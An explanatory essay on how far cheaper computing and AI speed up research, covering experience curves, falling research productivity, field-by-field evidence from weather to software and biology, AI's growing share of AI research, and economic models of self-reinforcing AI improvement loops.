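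It is hard to tell how much of the fall in cost comes from production. Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs also increase production. If both cost and production change exponentially, the data fit Wright's law and a plain trend over time equally well. François Lafond and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2022 study of American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended mostly on the needs of the war rather than on price. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and the other half to a trend independent of it. If this applies to other industries, building a product much faster would make it cheaper, but by less than the experience curve suggests.

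Researchers can replace some production experience, for example by simulating an assembly line before anyone builds it. They can also learn more from each unit made. Suppose better analysis of factory data made costs fall by 30% instead of 20% each time production doubled. If production doubled every two years, costs would then fall by 16% a year instead of 11%. But some faults appear only after months of use or in large production runs, and more analysts would not make them appear much sooner.

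### Research that achieves less and less

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity, which is a technology's percentage rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers working on it. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Dividing by wages keeps rising salaries from being counted as extra research effort, and converts spending on equipment into the number of researchers the same money could have hired.

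The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady exponential rate (k) of about 0.35 a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling about every two years. But keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the start, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline in almost every area they studied. On their narrower measure, research effort on corn and soybean seeds rose more than 20-fold between 1969 and 2009, yet yields grew no faster. Research effort on new drugs increased about ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, while the number approved each year less than doubled. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one by 2006. For the whole American economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s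 while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed the argument that followed. It found considerable agreement that a constant amount of research does not produce constant percentage gains on measures like these, though economists disagree more about why.

The earlier equation gives a way to compare fields. With R researchers, the growth rate is proportional to R × S^(−β), so research productivity falls β times as fast as the technology improves. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while performance grew by 35%, and 6.8/35 gives a β of about 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while productivity grew by a little over 1.6%, which gives a β of about 3.1. Corn comes out between 4.5 and 7.2, depending on which research counts.

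Research productivity fell a little faster each year in chips than in the whole economy. Chips still have the lower β because they improved much more over the same period. Research effort grew about 7% a year for chips and 4% for the economy, a difference far too small to explain why chips improved about twenty times as fast as the economy.

Extra research effort still mattered a great deal. A β of 0.2 implies that if the industry had kept the same number of researchers from 1971 onwards, chips would have become about 1,000 times denser by 2014. They actually became more than 3 million times denser. Permanently doubling research effort on chips would eventually make them about 32 times better than they would otherwise have been, while doubling it across the whole economy would make the economy about 25% more productive. In both cases growth speeds up at first and then returns to its old rate,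 so the gain is one-off. For growth to stay faster, research effort has to keep growing at a faster rate.

These figures depend on how progress is measured. Halving the width of transistors lets four times as many fit on a chip, so progress measured by width is half as fast as progress measured by count, and β is 0.4. The whole economy's 3.1 is an average over many industries, so it isn't a reliable guide to any one of them. It is close to the γd of 3 that produces a typical experience curve, but that may be a coincidence, since experience curves count units produced rather than researchers.

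The decline in research productivity may also partly reflect how companies choose projects. Some economists think a constant number of researchers can keep improving a product exponentially, and a growing research workforce mostly spreads across more products. Bloom and colleagues tried to rule this out by studying individual products, such as corn, where research productivity also fell. Economist Philip Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains why this evidence is not conclusive. Philippe Aghion and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that when a product becomes too hard to improve, companies can replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Streaming, for example, replaced discs that engineers could have kept refining at ever greater expense. Data on the old product would then make progress look harder than it is across the economy.

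Trammell thinks that growing difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity. In nearly all published versions of the rival theory, an economy could grow explosively just by concentrating its researchers on fewer products. Trammell finds this implausible, since any country or large company could have tried it.

One version, published by the economist Alwyn Young in 1998, avoids the problem by assuming that adding researchers to any one product soon stops helping. Trammell considers such a limit plausible, because even a huge and brilliant team probably couldn't double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If it holds, a sudden supply of AI researchers would speed up the improvement of existing products only to a certain point, and the remaining researchers would have to work on new products.

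Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested in 2019 that bureaucracy and changes in research culture have made scientists less productive. If he is right, the measured β partly reflects bad institutions, and reforming them could speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems doing research would lose some of their advantage if they had to wait for the same permits and grant committees.

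## What cheaper computing and AI have done for other fields so far

Weather forecasters, oil companies and drug makers have bought computing for decades while its price fell sharply. Their records show what happens to a field when one of its inputs improves as fast as computer chips have. AI is a newer input, and most measurements of its effects on other fields cover only the past few years.

### Five fields that used far more computing

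In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records from weather forecasting, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go. They measured computing power directly, whereas most earlier studies had measured spending on computers, which is a poor guide because a dollar buys more computing every year. For each field, they fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power, and calculated how much of the variation in performance it explained.

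| Field | Data | Gain from ten times as much computing | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Five programs that predict a protein's shape | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing a time trend |
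| Chess | Programs from 1957 to 2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | Programs since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% |

Computing helped weather forecasts improve steadily for decades, but each tenfold increase in computing power brought a gain of about the same size, so steady progress took exponentially more computing. The US weather agency, NOAA, increased its computing power by about 50% a year, or tenfold roughly every six years. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees, or about 1.5% a year.

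Whether progress in chess looks exponential depends on the scale, as in Felten's example. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies a program's odds of winning by about four, so by that measure chess programs also improved exponentially, though more slowly than computing. For forecasts, the error in degrees is closer to what users care about, and it fell only a little.

The percentages in the last column are less certain than they look. Two quantities that both rise smoothly over time will correlate whatever the cause, so some of the improvement attributed to computing may have come from better satellites or better equations. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers have tested the effect of computing directly. NOAA, for instance, can test the effect of a computer twice as fast by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. They also argue that organisations would be unlikely to have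 spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that didn't help.

These arguments show that computing helps, but not exactly how much. In chess, the 88% attributed to computing leaves only 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program could play at world-champion level on a desktop computer from 1994, so algorithms must have contributed a great deal. Because algorithms and hardware improved over the same years, computing's share in the fitted line includes much of the contribution from algorithms.

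The protein and oil figures are based on little data. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate the computing used. In oil, Thompson and colleagues began with four companies but kept only BP because data for the others were too sparse or unreliable. They estimate that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if its computing had stayed the same, because companies drill the easiest sites first. BP's computing power grew by 70% a year, enough to add about 10 points a year. Taken literally, these estimates mean that BP's success rate was falling despite exponential growth in computing. The exact figures are doubtful, but a field can clearly use a lot of computing just to offset the growing difficulty of its work.

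AI has since greatly reduced the computing needed to produce good weather forecasts. A conventional model solves equations for the movement of air and moisture for each forecast, while an AI model learns patterns from decades of past weather and needs very little computing per forecast once trained. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put such a model into daily service in February 2025. ECMWF reported that it was up to 20% better than the centre's conventional model on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Cutting errors by 20% would take about 15 years at NOAA's old rate of progress, although the gain from AI has so far been a single jump.

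### Cheaper research tools and more expensive drugs

New drugs became more expensive to develop even as research tools became far better, according to an essay for the OECD by Jack Scannell, who studies the drug industry's productivity. Between 1950 and 2010, researchers adopted DNA sequencing, automated screening of chemicals and computer-aided drug design, and several such tools became orders of magnitude cheaper. Yet a billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation, led to only about a hundredth as many approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2010 as in 1950.

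Scannell and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards. In their data, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises, the number of new drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years from 1950, a fall of about 7.4% a year.

Eroom's law is strong evidence against assuming that a field will improve quickly once some of its research steps do. However, the decline might have been steeper without the tools. The number of approvals is also a crude measure, because a small advance on an existing drug counts as much as a cure.

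The decline in new drugs per dollar seems to have ended in the early 2010s. The FDA approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024, while industry spending roughly doubled before adjusting for inflation. In *Talking About Eroom's Law*, the blogger tlint101 divided FDA approvals by spending figures from the American drug industry's trade association and got about 0.4 new drugs per billion dollars between 2012 and 2015, with a small rise afterwards. The calculation is informal, but Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues also reported in 2020 that the old trend had broken. If that trend had continued, the number of drugs per dollar would have fallen by another two-thirds between 2010 and 2024.

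Modern AI can't be the main reason for the turn, because drugs usually take ten years or more to get from discovery to approval. Those approved in the 2010s came mostly from research that began before drug companies had useful AI models.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that rapid progress in computing and AI was spreading to the economy as a whole. He uses "singularity" for a point after which this progress makes economic growth accelerate sharply. His answer to the title's question depends on how easily information (computers, software and what they produce) can replace other inputs such as labour.

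Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For two inputs that start out equally important, a standard formula is

Y = (½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, X is information, H is everything else, and all three start at 1. If X rises 100-fold while H stays the same, output rises about 30-fold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.25, output rises by only 26%, and further increases in X add almost nothing. An economy can therefore keep growing by replacing other inputs with ever cheaper information if σ is above 1, but the scarce input limits output if σ is below 1.

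Nordhaus worked out what an economy would look like as it approached a singularity and compared this with American data. The table is based on the summary of his six tests in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Measure | Expected near a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Share of income that goes to owners of capital | Approaches 100% | Rising, but about a century away at the current pace |
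| Price of capital goods | Falls very fast | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital compared with output | Rises | Slowly falling |
| Information's share of all capital | Approaches 100% | Rising, but more than a century away |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

He concluded that a singularity was not near. This is good evidence that decades of exponential progress in computing had not sped up growth in the rest of the economy during the period he studied.

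The tests are weaker evidence about the future. Nordhaus's data predate the current generation of AI, and extending a slow trend in a straight line will miss a process that starts slowly and then speeds up. The elasticity could also change, because a computer that can write software, answer customers and control machines as well as do accounts can replace many more workers than one that only does accounts.

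### Mathematics

AI has produced many research results in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. They include claimed solutions to famous problems such as the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group counts as one problem, about one problem in eleven led to a published result.

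OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If that figure covers only successful attempts, and failed ones took as long, the total was roughly 30 hours per result. Even that is very little computing for a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for years, provided the solution is correct.

Independent mathematicians had not confirmed the main claims in the days after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but the true share of faulty manuscripts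 could be higher because experts need months or years to check major results. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the release includes solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step and catch mistakes such as a wrong sign. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

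Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than writing the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the example of the unit-distance conjecture, the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. The ordinary proof is 18 pages long and the Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep result that also had to be translated. The FrontierMath Erdős test requires AI systems to solve open problems and translate the solutions into Lean, so a system could make a mathematical breakthrough and still fail.

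Formalisation can also be quick. OpenAI said it took 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

A correct proof may still be of little use if nobody can follow it, because other mathematicians need to understand it before they can use its methods elsewhere. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so hard to understand that he would have rejected it outright as a journal editor.

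OpenAI announced the unit-distance result in May, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August and 372 groups of results in October. These results show a large jump in the supply of proofs, and human checking has not sped up to match. They are weaker evidence that the rate of progress keeps rising, because OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and a single large improvement in its models could explain most of the increase.

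### Software

Software developers adopted AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, bundles of code changes that developers submit for review. It shared its data but took no part in the analysis. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

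Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. This increase also reflects other changes at the company over the same months. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using it, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase.

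Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted give smaller gains of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% gain could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as developers gain experience with the tools. They also treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen on AI and didn't limit its use.

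The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. The gain was much larger in code projects begun since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be chance).

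The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose only by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes. That is reassuring, but this measure would not reveal code that works now and becomes hard to maintain later.

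In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how far AI's gains in writing code carried through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, had much larger gains in writing code than in producing finished software.

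| Stage | Increase with all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The gap is even wider for agents that work alongside a developer, which increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that AI produces and the human work that follows. At that elasticity, a 100-fold increase in one input raises output by only 26% in the formula above.

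They also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

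Each generation of AI coding tools has increased developers' output further. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases rose by about 10% with autocomplete and 30% with all three generations. If new tools keep arriving every year or two with gains of this size, these one-off gains will amount to a faster steady rate of growth. Spread over the four years from 2022, a 30% gain in releases is about 7% a year.

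Gains are smaller across all developers than among keen adopters. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program that recognises AI-written code to examine more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly contributions by only 3.6%.

### Laboratory biology and drug trials

The best experiment on AI in the laboratory tested beginners, because governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet only or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps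 of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people who had AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who didn't (6.6%). With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents in one task, and both groups rated YouTube as their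 most helpful resource.

Newer models might do better than those in the trial, which were more than a year old by October 2026. The trial also shows little about professional biologists, who already have the practical skills that beginners lack. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40%. This is the companies' own figure and covers a single process. The gain is a one-off unless further rounds find more savings.

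Drugs discovered with AI have done well in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80% to 90% of them had passed, compared with roughly half of drugs in general. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% had succeeded, close to the usual rate, though only about ten drugs had got that far. If phase 1 success rose permanently from 50% to 85% and nothing else changed, companies would get 1.7 times as many drugs from the same number of candidates. Even if drugs per dollar rose by as much, that would reverse only about seven years of the decline in drugs per dollar known as Eroom's law.

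One of the most advanced of these drugs is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule that acts on it. In a trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Insilico sponsored the trial and each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial needs to confirm the benefit.

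### Chip layout and materials

Google has used AI since about 2020 to arrange the parts of its own AI chips. It reported in 2024 that the system had laid out 25 blocks of its latest chip with 6.2% less wiring than human experts needed, compared with 3.2% less for the chip two generations earlier. Shorter wires can save power and reduce delays, but 6% less wiring makes a chip only slightly better. For the rate of improvement to rise, AI would have to find new savings with each new chip.

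The method is also in dispute. Researchers led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce Google's 2021 results and found that older methods often did as well or better. Google replied that the researchers had skipped an important training step and used too little computing. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute by examining Google's own chips because the company has not published those designs.

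In materials science, AI has been far better at proposing new substances than at producing useful ones. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising candidates for laboratories to make. The next year, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Researchers at a robotic laboratory in California reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but outside chemists who reanalysed the data argued that none of them was new.

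In 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data behind the most striking figure for AI's effect on materials research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The 2024 paper, by an MIT doctoral student, claimed that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials.

### The evidence by field

So far, none of these fields has clearly kept improving at an increasing rate. The last column gives the strongest kind of spread the figures support.

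| Field | Measured change | Source of the figures | Kind of spread supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Errors fell about 1.5% a year for 45 years; AI is up to 20% better on some measures | Thompson and colleagues; ECMWF for its own AI model | Slow steady rate from computing, one-off gain from AI |
| Oil exploration | More successful wells at one company, offset by harder sites | Thompson and colleagues | Unclear |
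| Drug development | Drugs per dollar fell about a hundredfold by 2010 and have risen slightly since; better phase 1 results with AI | Scannell; Jayatunga and colleagues | None from cheaper tools, possible one-off gain from AI |
| Mathematics | 372 groups of results, with the main claims unconfirmed | OpenAI (self-reported) | One-off jump in output, too recent to show a rate |
| Software | 180% more commits, 30% more releases, no rise in app use | Demirer and colleagues | Repeated one-off gains, possibly a faster steady rate |
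| Laboratory biology | No significant effect on beginners' main result | Hong and colleagues | None shown with mid-2025 models |
| Chip layout | 6.2% less wiring | Google (self-reported, method disputed) | Small one-off gain |
| Materials | Hundreds of thousands of candidates, few shown to be useful | Google DeepMind (self-reported); Cheetham and Seshadri | One-off gain in proposing candidates, none shown in finished materials |

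## How self-improving AI could speed up research in other sectors

AI research is largely software work, such as writing training code, running experiments and analysing the results, and AI has already raised output in software. If AI makes this work faster, better models arrive sooner, and scientists in other fields can use them in their research. Some of those fields then help improve AI, for example by producing better chips or making the economy rich enough to buy more of them.

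### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

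Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into nested categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks, and a separate Claude model then graded Claude's contribution. Lenient grading could explain part of the reported 26% of internal AI research and development work led by Claude, but it would not explain the rise since February if Anthropic graded both months in the same way.

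The index counts tasks and doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents worked more hours than its human staff for the first time in March 2026. But the agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

Estimates of the speed-up are lower than the index might suggest. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the first detailed outside estimate. Anthropic had let METR's researchers see internal data, interview staff and examine results from unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development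 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that capabilities on Anthropic's own benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and concluded that growth in computing power did not explain it. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Either they overestimated their gains, or much of the time they saved did not lead to better models.

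METR's estimate has several weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Comparing only two periods cannot show whether the rate doubled once or keeps rising. Better evidence would have to come from the companies, but *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes their releases on this subject as patchy and voluntary.

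### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI progress is self-sustaining in its acceleration if it keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback has to be for this to happen. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and follow one extra point around the loop:

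1. A more capable model makes AI research more productive, by some percentage that nobody has measured well.
2. More research makes algorithms more efficient, so that training a model of a given quality takes less computing. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research inputs have also tripled, so 1% more research gives about 1% more efficiency in the long run.
3. More efficient algorithms raise capability. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

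If one extra point makes research 15% more productive, efficiency also rises by 15%, which adds about one more point (15 × 0.065 ≈ 1). Each point then leads to about one more, so 15% is the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold only if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues put the recent figure at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

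The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls for Anthropic to state what speed-up its leaders believe in, and favours having an outside party run such surveys. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% a point.

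But the 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Staff may have gained little from the first few of the 16 points and much more from the last few.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, each 1% of extra research is achieving less and the threshold is higher than 15%.

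Spending data could provide a separate check. Older estimates suggest that one extra index point is roughly equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI workers of the existing quality. If AI workers make up half of a lab's research spending, one point raises its total research effort by about half that, or 7% to 15%. On these numbers, a lab would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI workers to reach the threshold. No lab has published what share it spends on them.

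The calibration is therefore a reason to doubt that acceleration was self-sustaining up to mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about what happened afterwards. The index may also mostly reflect narrow skills that help AI research and little else.

### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other parts of AI that don't need new hardware. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport the materials, and build and run the factories.

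| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | Trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | Million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI labs can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another and engineers have to test new ideas physically. Production comes last because it includes the widest range of physical work.

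The loops can also reinforce one another. Forethought gives a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and a 90% chance that all three loops together would. For example, rapid software progress could make AI about a thousand times more efficient and then slow down, after which further gains would depend on better chips and new factories. These odds are rough judgements and leave out regulation and conflict, which could stop any of the loops.

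The 50% figure for software is based on uncertain evidence about the returns to research. Forethought's central estimate is that doubling the research effort on AI software leads to 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, so the range allows for either. For chips, doubling all research inputs has historically led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. Forethought expects fewer doublings from AI because it would add thinking but not laboratories or test equipment.

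The later loops also require AI to do much more than the first. A system that improves its own training code may be useless to a mining company, but AI and robots that run the whole chip supply chain would need skills in chemistry, materials, machinery and construction, which other industries also need. A chip production loop would therefore lead more directly to progress outside computing than a software loop would.

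### When two fields help each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines loops like these in one mathematical model of a network of fields, where progress in one field can make research in another more productive. Economists call this effect a spillover.

Take a network of two fields, software (S) and computer hardware (H). In each, progress gets harder as the field advances, but advances in the other field help:

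growth rate of S = S^(−β_S) × H^(φ_S)

growth rate of H = H^(−β_H) × S^(φ_H)

As before, β measures how quickly progress gets harder. The new symbol, φ, measures spillover. If φ_S is 0.5, chips that are 1% better raise the growth rate of software by 0.5%.

Software's growth rate rises only if the help from better chips outweighs the growing difficulty of software research. For that, chips must improve more than β_S/φ_S times as fast as software. By the same reasoning, the growth rate of chips rises only if they improve less than φ_H/β_H times as fast as software. Both can happen together only if the first number is smaller than the second, which gives the condition

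β_S · β_H < φ_S · φ_H

Suppose β is 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, so that each field would slow down on its own, and both spillovers are 0.5. Software then accelerates only if chips improve more than 2 times as fast as software, and chips accelerate only if they improve less than 2.5 times as fast as software. Any ratio between 2 and 2.5 meets both conditions, so the two fields can keep accelerating together. If both spillovers are only 0.4, the ratio would have to be above 2.5 for software and below 2 for chips, which is impossible, so growth slows. A small change in spillover can therefore determine whether the two fields accelerate together or slow down.

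AI creates such spillovers directly when it does research. Let f_S be the share of software research tasks that AI performs, and f_H the share for chip research. Suppose that 1% better software or 1% better chips gives 1% more effective AI labour (the amount of useful work AI can do). Software research effort then rises by f_S percent and chip research effort by f_H percent, so the spillovers φ_S and φ_H equal f_S and f_H respectively.

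Each field now also helps itself, which offsets part of its growing difficulty. β_S therefore becomes β_S − f_S, and β_H becomes β_H − f_H. The condition is now

(β_S − f_S) × (β_H − f_H) < f_S · f_H

Multiplying out the left side and dividing by β_S · β_H turns this into f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1. Since the returns to research, r, are equal to 1/β in the simplest model, the condition is also

f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H > 1

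### Adding the rest of the economy

Better technology also makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can afford more chips and more research. Davidson and colleagues include this loop in their full condition:

f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1−α) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of the tasks in producing ordinary goods and services that AI performs |
| f_S, f_H | Shares of the research tasks in AI software and in computer hardware that AI performs |
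| f_A | Share of the research tasks that AI performs in all other technology |
| r_S, r_H, r_A | Long-run percentage improvement in each of these technologies from 1% more research effort |
| α | Share of the economy's income that goes to owners of machines, buildings and other capital |

The formula makes sense if effective AI labour is the product of software quality, chip quality and spending on chips, so that a 1% rise in any of them gives 1% more AI labour. We can then trace what happens when some outside cause raises AI labour by 1%.

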